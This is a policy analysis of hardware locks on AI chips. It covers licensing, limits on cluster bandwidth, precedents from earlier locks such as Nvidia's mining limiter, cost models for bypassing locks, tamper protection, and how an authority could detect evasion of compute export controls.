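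For the set of 128, a developer would need to cut communication another 16-fold to bring the slowdown from 160 times to ten. The simplest way would be to communicate every 480 steps instead of every 30. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed give mixed evidence on whether this would work. A model with 150 million parameters trained about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with conventional training. At 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500.

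Rahman expects larger models to cope better, based on later experiments, and estimates the efficiency that remains after H local steps as

1 − α log10(H)

where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. Going from 30 steps to 480 would then cost only six percentage points. If that is right, a 1 Mb/s limit has much less margin than it seems to have. But Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and nobody has tested the formula at frontier scale.

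### What slow links cost

Rahman, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied whether a well-funded developer could evade a ban on large training runs by spreading the chips over many small sites. In the main scenario, each site (or node) has at most the performance of 16 H100s, and the developer has about two years. The table gives the cheapest hardware that would deliver the equivalent of 10^25 operations in one cluster.

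| Bandwidth per node | Nodes | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, the hardware costs about three times as much as for a single cluster, which a rich developer could afford. The cost rises about 90-fold as bandwidth falls from 100 to 10 Mb/s. The table stops there and gives no cost for the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest, but the trend supports a strict limit.

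Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps one of the least viable countermeasures, because an authority can't stop evaders from buying fast internet connections. That objection applies to caps on the internet connection but not to a limit built into the chips, since a faster connection doesn't help if the chip itself can't send data any faster. The table therefore supports fixed sets, as long as their enforcement works.

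The same table shows how little data a bridge would have to carry if the enforcement failed. One compromised chip with a 100 Mb/s connection would give a small set everything it needed for the $30.7 million version. Progress in low-communication training makes each compromised chip more useful, so it weakens a fixed set even when the limit itself is strict enough.

The main loss in Rahman's model comes from averaging many copies. Efficiency falls from 80 per cent with two nodes to 37 per cent with 34 and 15 per cent with 625. Compression reduces efficiency by only about 1 per cent, and infrequent communication usually by 2 to 10 per cent. Each node's small memory causes a separate loss, since the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal. As a result, a well-designed run in one cluster could produce a model as good as the 34-node run's with 6.4 × 10^24 operations.

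These estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from real experiments by factors of up to 300 in model size and 250 in the number of copies. Rahman's simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that all nodes finish each round together. But it includes only techniques that researchers have already demonstrated, and Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulation's original assumptions.

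### Whether a slowdown is enough

A limit that fails to stop distributed training could still be worth having. Few developers would choose to pay three times as much for a model, and Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive today, although developers might accept it if regulation left them no better option. Lost efficiency is also harder to make up for a buyer who can't easily get more chips.

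How much a delay matters depends on how fast everyone else is moving. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting, on the reasoning that a run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better hardware, better methods and more money:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. A tenfold slowdown would stretch a three-month run to two and a half years, so a developer could no longer compete.

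The same slowdown is less effective under an international agreement that holds back progress. Rahman assumes slower growth in that case, which raises T to about two years and gives a developer who cheats more time to finish. A country under export controls would be somewhere in between. If its hardware and spending stayed constant while its software kept improving at the recent rate of threefold a year, T would be about 11 months.

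A slowdown is also less useful for permanently keeping a particular dangerous capability out of someone's hands. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year makes up for a tenfold slowdown in about two years and a hundredfold one in a little over four. If chips last three years, only the hundredfold slowdown would outlast the hardware. This is a strong reason to set the limit as low as inference allows from the start.

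Scher and Thiergart doubt that better training methods will close the gap completely, because a token takes far fewer bits than a gradient. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of these methods, leaves open how far they can keep up with the frontier. The runs published so far can't settle the question, because even the slowest link reported for Covenant-72B was 110 times as fast as the suggested limit.

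A more useful experiment would train the same model on the same data twice, once in an ordinary cluster and once in dozens of sets with 1 Mb/s channels, then repeat the comparison with larger models. If the slowdown stayed near a hundredfold as the models grew, a fixed set would be a real restraint for as long as its enforcement held. If the slowdown fell towards tenfold, a fixed set would be suitable only where a delay of a year or two was enough. O'Gara and colleagues note that this uncertainty affects offline licensing less, because a chip without a licence can't contribute to training however little it needs to communicate.

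## How earlier hardware locks have held up

No AI chip on the market has either restriction, so most of the evidence on how well enforcement would hold comes from locks on other products. The well-documented cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they are a biased sample because researchers publish the attacks that work, while anyone who profits from a bypass has reason to keep it secret. The cases are more useful for showing why locks fail.

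### The phone security processor

In its January 2024 report, CNAS reviewed the track record of similar technology and identified the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's iPhones, as the relative success. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, calls the Enclave the review's counter-example and agrees that it has largely held up in recent years. CNAS went further in its December working paper and called it "highly reliable".

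Apple says the Secure Enclave has its own root of trust, encryption engine and protected memory, so it doesn't have to rely on the phone's main processor for these. The security module that CNAS proposes for AI chips would have a similar role.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) gives a less favourable account. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine. According to the paper, some phone TEEs, such as the Secure Enclave, are meant to resist physical attacks, but attackers have still targeted them. The two accounts are compatible because a lock can protect most phones most of the time even if experts sometimes get past it. That level of protection is usually good enough for a phone.

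Most phone owners also want the Enclave to work, because it protects their data and makes their phones less attractive to thieves, so they have good reason to install Apple's fixes. A smuggler with a licensed AI chip would have every reason to refuse such fixes. Another of CNAS's examples, Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres, is limited as a precedent in the same way, because Google owns the chips and wants the checks to work.

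CNAS acknowledges in its January report that existing commercial products usually aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it doesn't claim they would be enough.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent is a limit that Nvidia placed on one of its GPUs in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn currency by having GPUs repeat a calculation as fast as possible, were buying up cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would recognise the calculation used to mine Ethereum's currency, Ether, and run it at about half speed. Games and other work would run normally.

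A spokesperson confirmed in IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* that Nvidia chose to limit Ether mining because Ether was considered the most profitable currency to mine on a GPU. The company also announced a separate line of more power-efficient processors without display outputs for professional miners. Miners therefore had a lawful alternative to bypassing the limit, as Intel On Demand customers do.

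In February, before the card went on sale, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would need to hack only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060, and that such locks had a poor long-term record. Nvidia had some protection, because the card checked the signatures on its drivers and start-up firmware and would have rejected an altered driver.

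The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February with a limit on cryptocurrency mining. Users didn't have to alter anything to get around it, because in the second week of March Nvidia released a test driver without the complete limit to developers and some Windows users. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that their cards were mining at full speed. Nvidia had confirmed the problem by 16 March, 19 days after the launch. In TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, there had been claims that several layers of security would make the limit unhackable.

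Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it still had their copies. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that those copies would work indefinitely because the driver carried Nvidia's genuine signature, which the cards accepted, and had no expiry date. Every earlier driver for the card had included the limit, so this release gave miners their first driver without it.

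The driver did not defeat the limit completely. It ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of its other checks for mining still worked. But the limit had failed for many small miners in less than three weeks. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the limit's original purpose.

The bypass earned miners a modest amount. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card made about $5 a day in profit. At half speed it would have made roughly half that, so the bypass was worth about $2.50 a day per card, or around $900,000 a year to someone with 1,000 cards.

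A firmware-based offline licence could fail in the same way. Chip makers need internal test versions of their firmware, and some of these would presumably run without a licence. If the maker signed one with its normal key and released it by mistake, every chip that could load it would be free of the restriction. Rollback protection blocks only old firmware, so it wouldn't help. The maker could reduce the risk by signing its test versions with a separate key that only its test chips accept.

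### A repair that customers wouldn't tolerate

The copy protection on ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs failed even though updates were available. CyberLink's *PowerDVD*, which plays these discs on computers, protected playback with SGX, a TEE in some Intel processors. When researchers found flaws in SGX, computers needed a start-up firmware update to fix them.

CyberLink could have refused to play discs on computers without the update. But *How Stuff Gets eXposed* points out that few computers could play the discs anyway, and that making their owners update the firmware would have been impractical. The researchers found that the program still worked on computers with the old flaws, which let them get at its protected code and document the copy-protection method.

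A licensing authority would face the same choice whenever someone found a flaw in an AI chip's firmware. CNAS's proposal to withhold licences from chips without the latest fix works only if the authority is willing to stop lawful data centres that are slow to install it. The authority would have one advantage over CyberLink, because companies with thousands of AI chips employ people who can install updates, while home users often struggle to. But if the authority made exceptions for important customers, their chips would remain open to attack.

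### Protected execution in servers

Recent research has tested TEEs in server processors, which are closer to AI chips than phones or Blu-ray software are. In 2025, researchers found that someone with physical access could defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD servers, and that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, SecurityWeek reported. In 2026, another group showed that brief physical access, combined with control of a server's software, could defeat Intel's protections and, to a lesser extent, AMD's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

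Both manufacturers responded that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) said the first finding didn't change its position. The researchers who made the second finding said a simple software update couldn't fix the problem.

That position is reasonable for cloud computing, but it means these products offer little assurance when the hardware's owner may be the attacker.

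The findings undermine attestation more than the licence check, because an authority that relied on signed reports from chips could receive false ones. Both attacks targeted server memory, and neither shows that someone could load unapproved firmware onto a GPU or reset its licence meter.

The cases differ in who attacked the lock and in what the maker could do afterwards:

| Lock | Attackers | What they stood to gain | Would one success spread? | Could the maker repair it? |
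|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Secure Enclave | Thieves, researchers and owners who want unapproved software | Access to a phone or its data | Yes, if the flaw is in code that many phones share | Usually, unless the flaw is in fixed start-up code |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Miners who owned the cards | About $2.50 a day per card | Yes, to any RTX 3060 in a suitable computer | No, because the signed driver kept working |
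| Blu-ray protection using SGX | Researchers | Knowledge of the copy-protection method | Yes, once they published the method | Yes, but enforcing the update would have shut out customers |
| TEEs in Intel and AMD servers | Researchers | Publishable results | The method would, but each server requires physical access | Not with a simple software update, in the 2026 case |

### Whether a state would do better than a phone hacker

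Rohlf doubts that the iPhone's record is much of a guide to export controls. Breaking into a phone has much smaller consequences than defeating a lock on AI chips, so a state that wanted the computing power would invest far more in breaking the lock. He expects such an attacker to study the firmware for flaws and to try to steal the source code, including from the devices of the engineers who wrote it. Designers should therefore assume that someone will find and use any weakness. O'Gara and colleagues also want protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

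The potential gains support Rohlf's argument. Lifting the mining limit doubled a card's output on one task. In RAND's version, an unlicensed AI chip would keep only 1 per cent of its performance, so a bypass would increase its output a hundredfold on every task. Miners also had less need for the RTX 3060, because they could buy Nvidia's mining processors or other GeForce cards that had no limit. A buyer barred from importing AI chips has fewer alternatives, although Rohlf notes that a lock achieves nothing if the buyer can get equally powerful chips without one. He adds that China had signalled plans for at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

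The failures of earlier locks are more informative than their successes. A lock that failed because of an ordinary mistake would also fail against a state, but one that has withstood phone thieves may never have faced an effort comparable to a state's.

Locks on AI chips may hold up better than those on consumer devices. Once someone publishes a way to break a consumer lock, it can fail everywhere, because each owner needs the method to work on only one device and can tolerate occasional crashes. The operator of an AI data centre has to make thousands of chips work together. Petrie suggests that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be difficult to apply reliably on that scale.

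Suppose tampering leaves each chip working but causes it to fail once every 1,000 days on average. Someone with a single chip would barely notice. A training cluster of 10,000 such chips would have ten extra failures a day, or one every 2.4 hours, and each could interrupt the whole run. The failures would matter less to a company that used the chips to answer customers' questions, since the other chips could carry on when one failed.

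Failures of modified chips would also be less serious for someone bypassing a fixed set. In the earlier example of 16,384 chips in sets of 64, an attacker using low-communication training had to compromise only 256 chips. At the same failure rate, one of those would fail about every four days. The difficulty of running modified chips therefore protects a licensing scheme much better than it protects a fixed set.

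Neither scheme has this protection against a software bypass. Users bypassed the RTX 3060's mining limit with unmodified cards and a genuine Nvidia driver, so the cards had no physical damage to make them unreliable. An AI data centre could install a faulty firmware release on 10,000 chips with its normal management tools. Rohlf likewise distinguishes a programming error shared by every chip from an attack that has to extract a different key from each one.

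The argument about reliability is therefore convincing only if the firmware and signing keys stay secure, so that an attacker has to tamper with each chip individually. The mining limit gives little reason to expect firmware alone to provide that security. It was only one case, and Nvidia had less at stake than it would with an export-control lock, since it sold the card whether or not the buyer was a miner. But the limit failed even though the signature checks apparently worked, because Nvidia signed the wrong file.

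Tests on AI chips themselves would be more useful than any of these comparisons. In its January report, CNAS suggested a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips. A winning entry would show designers a weakness before anyone relied on the lock, but an unclaimed prize would be only weak evidence of security, because a state that had found a bypass would gain more by keeping it secret than by claiming the prize.

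## Estimating and raising the cost of a bypass

A lock on an AI chip is strong enough if breaking it costs more than the attacker gains. Petrie and Aarne apply this standard to their own design, which aims to make circumvention unprofitable for most attackers most of the time. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that short-notice inspections under the convention made secret violations more costly. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the convention never had a permanent inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

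### A test for whether a bypass pays

An attacker pays some costs only once, such as finding a flaw, buying equipment and developing a reliable method. Other costs recur with every chip, such as labour and the chips that failed attempts ruin. A bypass pays if

F + cN < V

where F is the one-time cost, c is the cost per chip, N is the number of chips the attacker modifies and V is the total value gained.

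Nobody has published an estimate of F or c for an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best protective enclosures available today, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. The figures here are therefore assumptions that show how the test works. Suppose the one-time cost, F, is $50 million, and compare an attack whose cost per chip, c, is $500 with one where it is $20,000.

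| Chips unlocked | Total cost per chip at $500 each | Total cost per chip at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,500 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,500 | $25,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $20,500 |

If unlocking a chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker, the cheaper attack is profitable above about 1,700 chips and the more expensive one above 5,000. Spread over 100,000 chips, the one-time cost of the cheaper attack is only $500 per chip, so doubling it would hardly matter. The cost of unlocking each additional chip does not fall as the number of chips grows, and if it were above $30,000, the attacker would lose money on every chip.

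Designers therefore try to make the cost of a bypass grow with every chip. Rohlf argues that an attacker's costs should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design fails this requirement if all the chips share a software flaw that allows a bypass.

Failed attempts can make a cheap attack expensive. If half of all attempts destroy the chip, the attacker loses, on average, one chip for each one that works. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, an attack that costs $500 per attempt then costs $31,000 per working chip.

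O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design of chips so that a bypass developed for one design fails on the others. If the 10,000 chips came in five designs and each needed its own $50 million project, the one-time cost would rise from $5,000 to $25,000 a chip. Replacing chips regularly also helps if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that the equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper, partly because manufacturers need it to find faults. An estimate of c made in the year of sale could therefore be much too high a few years later.

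The value of an unlocked chip is uncertain too. A company that could smuggle in chips with no lock wouldn't pay more to unlock a chip than to smuggle one in. A government with no other source of chips might value 10,000 working ones at far more than their market price.

Fixed sets are much cheaper to bypass than licences in the earlier example of 16,384 chips in sets of 64, where an attacker using low-communication training had to compromise only 256 chips. At $20,000 each plus the one-time $50 million, that costs $55 million, or about $3,400 for each chip in the cluster. Unlocking licences on all 16,384 would cost $378 million, or about $23,000 a chip. The one-time cost is over 90 per cent of the cost of joining the sets, so raising the cost of modifying each chip adds little to the total unless the increase is enormous.

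### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie notes that cyber attackers usually have the advantage over defenders because they have to succeed only once. The 2025 off-switch design is meant to reverse this with the thousands of security blocks described earlier. Each block has its own licence and allowance, and does a small but essential share of the chip's work. A small processor on the chip collects a fresh random number from every block and sends the numbers to the authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a separate licence for each number.

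The processor that carries these messages needs little protection, because the blocks trust nothing outside themselves. An attacker who controlled it could drop or delay licences but couldn't forge one.

Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Most of each block's transistors are in the circuit that checks signatures. The estimate assumes a compact version of this circuit, with about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors per gate. A random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors.

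Ansari thinks this budget is tight. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such a small circuit against information leaks and deliberately induced errors takes considerable extra area and power. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 5 per cent of the chip's total. That might still be acceptable, since Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of about 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 1 or 2 per cent otherwise.

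The authority would also have far more signing to do. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, each round of renewals would need a billion licences, or about 1,650 a second if renewals were weekly. Computers can sign that fast, but a key in constant use is harder to guard than one that officials use occasionally.

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 a chip for 10,000 chips, over three times the $30,000 assumed above, but only $10,000 a chip for 100,000. Petrie also hopes to resist open attacks by a state that might have helped design or manufacture the chips and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

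### What redundancy adds

Suppose an attacker can defeat any one block with 99.9 per cent reliability. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 0.005 per cent. The attack would work on roughly one chip in 22,000. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Reliability against one block | Chance of defeating 1,000 blocks | Chance of defeating 10,000 blocks |
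|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker who improved from 99.9 to 99.999 per cent would therefore go from almost certain failure to 90 per cent success.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to defeat every block. Petrie states this in one place, but elsewhere says that an attacker would need to disable the majority. The difference matters because an attack that defeats each block with 99.9 per cent reliability fails on an average of only ten blocks per chip. If the chip could still give correct results with 20 blocks undefeated, the attack would succeed on 99.8 per cent of chips. Petrie argues that a fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation. But makers often sell large processors with a few faulty units switched off, so the blocks would have to control parts that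 the chip can't do without.

A further assumption is that the attacker gets only one try at each block. If a failed attempt does no damage, the attacker can try again. Petrie would therefore place the security transistors beside those doing the essential work, so that a small mistake ruins both. Each block could also keep several copies of its allowance counter, so that altering one wouldn't be enough. Another kind of attack briefly disturbs the chip to make a check give the wrong answer. Petrie would have the blocks run their checks at random times, which makes it hard for a single disturbance to affect them all.

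Even a perfectly reliable attack could take a long time. If a machine needed one minute per block, a chip with 10,000 blocks would take a week. 100 machines would need almost two years to attack 10,000 such chips.

Ansari considers it economically implausible for anyone, even a state, to alter thousands of chips individually. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They think a state openly breaking an agreement might assign thousands of experts to the problem and develop a systematic way to disable the protection on many chips. The one-minute assumption supports Ansari if the attacker has to deal with each block separately, but it doesn't cover an attack that defeats thousands of blocks at once.

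### When the blocks fail together

The blocks on a chip are copies of one circuit. A mistake in its design could give an attacker a single method that works on every block of every chip. If q is the probability that such a flaw exists and the attacker finds it, the chance of defeating a chip becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.000045

If q is 1 per cent, the total is slightly over 1 per cent, about 220 times the figure for independent blocks. Doubling the number of blocks would leave the total at about 1 per cent.

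Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of block would help here. Suppose half of the 10,000 blocks use a second design, and the attacker finds a flaw that defeats every block of the first design. If the attack on each of the other 5,000 blocks were 99.9 per cent reliable, the attacker would still have a 0.7 per cent chance of defeating them all.

One alternative uses no cryptography. The maker stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each month the block requests 50 of those bits at random and works only if the licence contains them. Allowing for restarts, Petrie expects about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. The owner would then know about half of the 50 bits in a typical new request and have to guess the other 25. At one guess a second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

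That figure is optimistic, because some requests would by chance cover mostly bits the owner already knew. A real design would need a longer secret or a strict limit on new requests. The authority would also have to guard its copies of the secrets. If half the blocks on a million chips worked this way, the secrets would fill about 6 terabytes, which a thief could carry away on one hard drive.

Mixing designs doesn't help if an attacker can run a training program using only parts of the chip that no block controls. One missed path could be enough for a bypass, so the layout audit that Petrie recommends matters more than the number of blocks.

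A stolen signing key also defeats every kind of block that accepts it. A designer could give different groups of blocks on the same chip different keys, each held by a different organisation, but any one of those organisations could then stop the chip.

Ansari thinks the most serious threat from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. As with a design flaw or a stolen key, the cost per chip falls toward zero as more chips are unlocked. If a backdoor cost $50 million, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $5,000 each, and unlocking a million would cost $50 each.

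### One guarded processor instead

The main alternative, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), leaves the checks to the guarantee processor mentioned earlier, which sits in the same protective case as the AI chip. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions for the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, so it can stop the chip without relying on the chip's own circuits. Ansari points out that nobody has published how this arrangement affects performance.

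The case contains sensors that detect signs of a break-in, such as a change in the electrical properties of a fine mesh in its walls. The device then responds before the attacker can reach the processor. O'Gara and colleagues call this *tamper-respondent* protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

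For licensing, wiping the device's secret keys after tampering may not be enough. It stops the device from signing false reports, but the AI chip might still compute. The device could instead wipe firmware that the chip needs to run, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could then restart every chip with one copy of the firmware, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak. Permanently damaging the chip avoids this problem. The device could do this with a voltage surge or by changing one-time fuses throughout the chip, though the fuses would have to be part of the chip's original design.

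Destroying chips also harms honest owners when the sensors give a false alarm. If each case gave one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, an owner of 10,000 chips in separate cases would lose ten a year. Ordinary failures would destroy 500 a year at the 5 per cent annual rate assumed earlier for replacements. The sensors would destroy as many if each case gave a false alarm every 20 years on average.

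The sensors need power even when the chip is in storage or on a ship. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the design, suggests batteries or a fail-safe that disables the device if it loses power. With the fail-safe, cutting the power wouldn't help an attacker, but a flat battery could destroy a lawful owner's chip.

A larger case is easier to fit around existing equipment, but it protects each chip less. Nvidia's NVL72 system puts 72 AI chips in one rack. If breaking into a case around the whole rack cost $20,000, the attacker would pay about $280 a chip. One false alarm could also destroy all 72 chips. Owners couldn't open the case to replace a failed chip, so they might have to buy spares in advance.

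Some evidence suggests that strong enclosures are possible. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for equipment that protects cryptographic keys. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip.

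| | Distributed security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| What a physical attacker must do | Defeat almost every block on each chip | Get into each case without triggering the response |
| What could defeat many devices at once | A flaw in the block design, an uncontrolled path or a stolen key | A flaw in the guarantee processor or its software, a blind spot in the sensors or a stolen key |
| Repair after sale | Impossible if the flaw is in the circuits | Possible for software flaws, if the owner installs the update |
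| What it can control | Whether the chip works | Licences, cluster size and detailed rules on training |
| Use with existing chips | No | Possibly, as an addition to existing equipment |

Ansari's main concern about FlexHEG is that one processor is a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so a backdoor in one wouldn't decide the outcome. This resembles mixing several kinds of security block. Using three processors doesn't help if they all run the same flawed software.

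For a scheme that only has to switch chips on or off, distributed blocks seem to resist physical tampering better, because an attacker must repeat the work thousands of times on each chip. FlexHEG is more useful if the rules might change or a flaw might need fixing. A designer could also use both, and Petrie lists a protective case among the possible defences for chips with security blocks.

The flexHEG memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated either design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne estimate that even after a chip maker starts work, chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in frontier AI development.

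### Why two schemes can fail as one

An authority worried about both smuggling and large training runs could put a licence and a fixed set on the same chip, which looks like two layers of protection. If only the licence failed, a smuggler could use the chips but couldn't easily combine them into a frontier cluster. If only the fixed set failed, the authority could still stop the chips from working by withholding licences.

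Offline licensing and fixed-set limits may depend on the same parts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes operating licences and a maximum cluster size among the rules that one guarantee processor could enforce. If both checks were implemented in firmware, they would probably run in code that the same root of trust verifies. An attacker who defeated that root of trust could load firmware with neither check, so the second restriction would not raise the cost of the attack.

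Suppose, for illustration, that each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of failing while the chips are in use. If the failures are independent, both schemes fail 1 per cent of the time. If instead there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared part fails and defeats both, and the rest of the risk is independent, both fail 5.3 per cent of the time. Improving the licence check or the bandwidth limit could never bring that figure below 5 per cent.

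To get two independent layers, a designer would have to put them in separate hardware. For example, security blocks on the AI chip could enforce the licence while a network card from another manufacturer enforced the bandwidth limit. Each would need its own root of trust and signing key. The limit would also have to cover the direct links between chips, because their traffic doesn't pass through a network card.

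A smuggler might replace the network card. O'Gara and colleagues describe a defence called component pairing, in which parts check each other's identity and don't work in new combinations. Pairing makes the card harder to replace, but it can also make the licence and the fixed set depend on the same firmware. If the AI chip's firmware checked the card's identity, an attacker who replaced that firmware could swap the card as well. Before counting the licence and the fixed set as two layers, an authority should therefore ask for a list of every part and key that both depend on.

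### Which standard to demand

The flexHEG memo calls for a check that even highly sophisticated tampering cannot feasibly bypass without leaving the device permanently unusable. The 2025 report on FlexHEG keeps the goal of resisting attacks by states, but says early versions may have to compromise on security.

Ansari instead argues for tamper evidence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Bypassing the lock should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with it. A state might still succeed, but its tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find later.

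The cost test shows why traces can be enough. An attacker who fears discovery also has to consider the expected penalty, so a bypass pays only if

F + cN + pL < V

where p is the chance of being caught and L is the resulting loss. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the tampering, and discovery would cost the owner $1 billion in lost future chip supplies and other penalties. The expected penalty is $200 million, or $20,000 a chip for 10,000 chips. It raises the total cost of the $500 attack from $5,500 to $25,500 a chip, slightly more than the $20,000 attack costs without inspections.

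Tamper evidence should also be easier to build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the methods could be deployed within one to three years. Some of them are imperfect, and attackers have reportedly defeated Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips undetected would be much harder.

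Tamper evidence is also easier to test than tamper-proofing. An authority could give a team of experts a batch of sealed chips, let them tamper with some, and see whether inspectors could pick those out. To show that a chip is tamper-proof, the authority would have to show that no relevant attacker could afford to defeat it, and one team's failure to do so is only weak evidence of that.

But the penalty term disappears if nobody inspects the chips or the owner doesn't care about being caught. Only F and c can then deter a smuggler, and a device that destroys the chip when someone tampers with it raises c.

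Neither standard covers a bypass that doesn't alter the hardware. Miners bypassed Nvidia's mining limit without physically tampering with the card, so a seal would not have revealed it. An authority should therefore require secure firmware and well-guarded signing keys whichever physical standard it chooses.

Tamper evidence is a reasonable minimum for domestic rules or an agreement with regular inspections. An authority should also require tamper response and independent estimates of the cost per chip of a bypass for exports with a high risk of smuggling. If a government would sell chips to a potentially hostile state only because the chips had a lock, it would need something close to the memo's original standard, which no published design has been shown to meet.

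## Detecting a bypass and restoring enforcement

A bypassed chip keeps computing without alerting the authority, so the authority has to rely on indirect signs to detect the bypass. Its options after that depend on whether the chip's owner still needs anything from it.

### What an authority could observe

Some evidence of whether a bypass has occurred comes from the chip or its owner, who may be able to fake it. Other evidence comes from people and instruments outside the chip.

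| Sign | Where it comes from | Could the owner fake or hide it? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requests stop | The owner | Yes, by ordering licences they don't need | Idle or retired chips |
| An attestation report doesn't match the approved firmware | The chip | Yes, with the chip's private key or control of the part that measures the firmware | A late update |
| A reply arrives too slowly for the chip's declared location | The chip and an outside clock | Only with a copy of the chip's private key | A congested network |
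| Chips are absent at an inspection | The inspector | Possibly, with replicas | Repairs |
| A building draws power when its chips should have stopped | The electricity supplier | With difficulty | Other equipment |
| Chips turn up somewhere else | Witnesses and sales records | Not by altering the chip | An authorised resale |

Licence requests are the easiest sign to monitor. If a few bypassed chips stop requesting licences, they can pass for retired ones, but a sudden drop in requests is harder to explain. An owner of 10,000 chips would normally retire around 64 a week, so if 500 stopped requesting licences in one week, the authority should ask why.

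An attestation report can reveal that an owner has changed a chip's firmware if the root of trust is intact, because the chip will sign an accurate description of the changed firmware. If the root of trust has failed too, the report can describe firmware the chip isn't running. A report that shows approved firmware is therefore weaker evidence than one that shows changed firmware.

The authority can check electricity use without relying on what the chips report. At up to 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s can draw about 7 megawatts. If the authority has stopped their licences and the building's consumption doesn't fall, something is still running.

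Inspectors can also be deceived. In a case filed in March 2026, US prosecutors described an intermediary in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million of this equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that replica servers were set up to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

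An inspector who only counts servers could miss replicas. A better test is to make selected chips sign a random number while their server is disconnected from outside networks, so that the server can't pass the request to a real chip elsewhere. This works as long as nobody has copied the chips' private keys.

The inspector can test a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner has moved 500 of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 59 serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one whose chip is missing.

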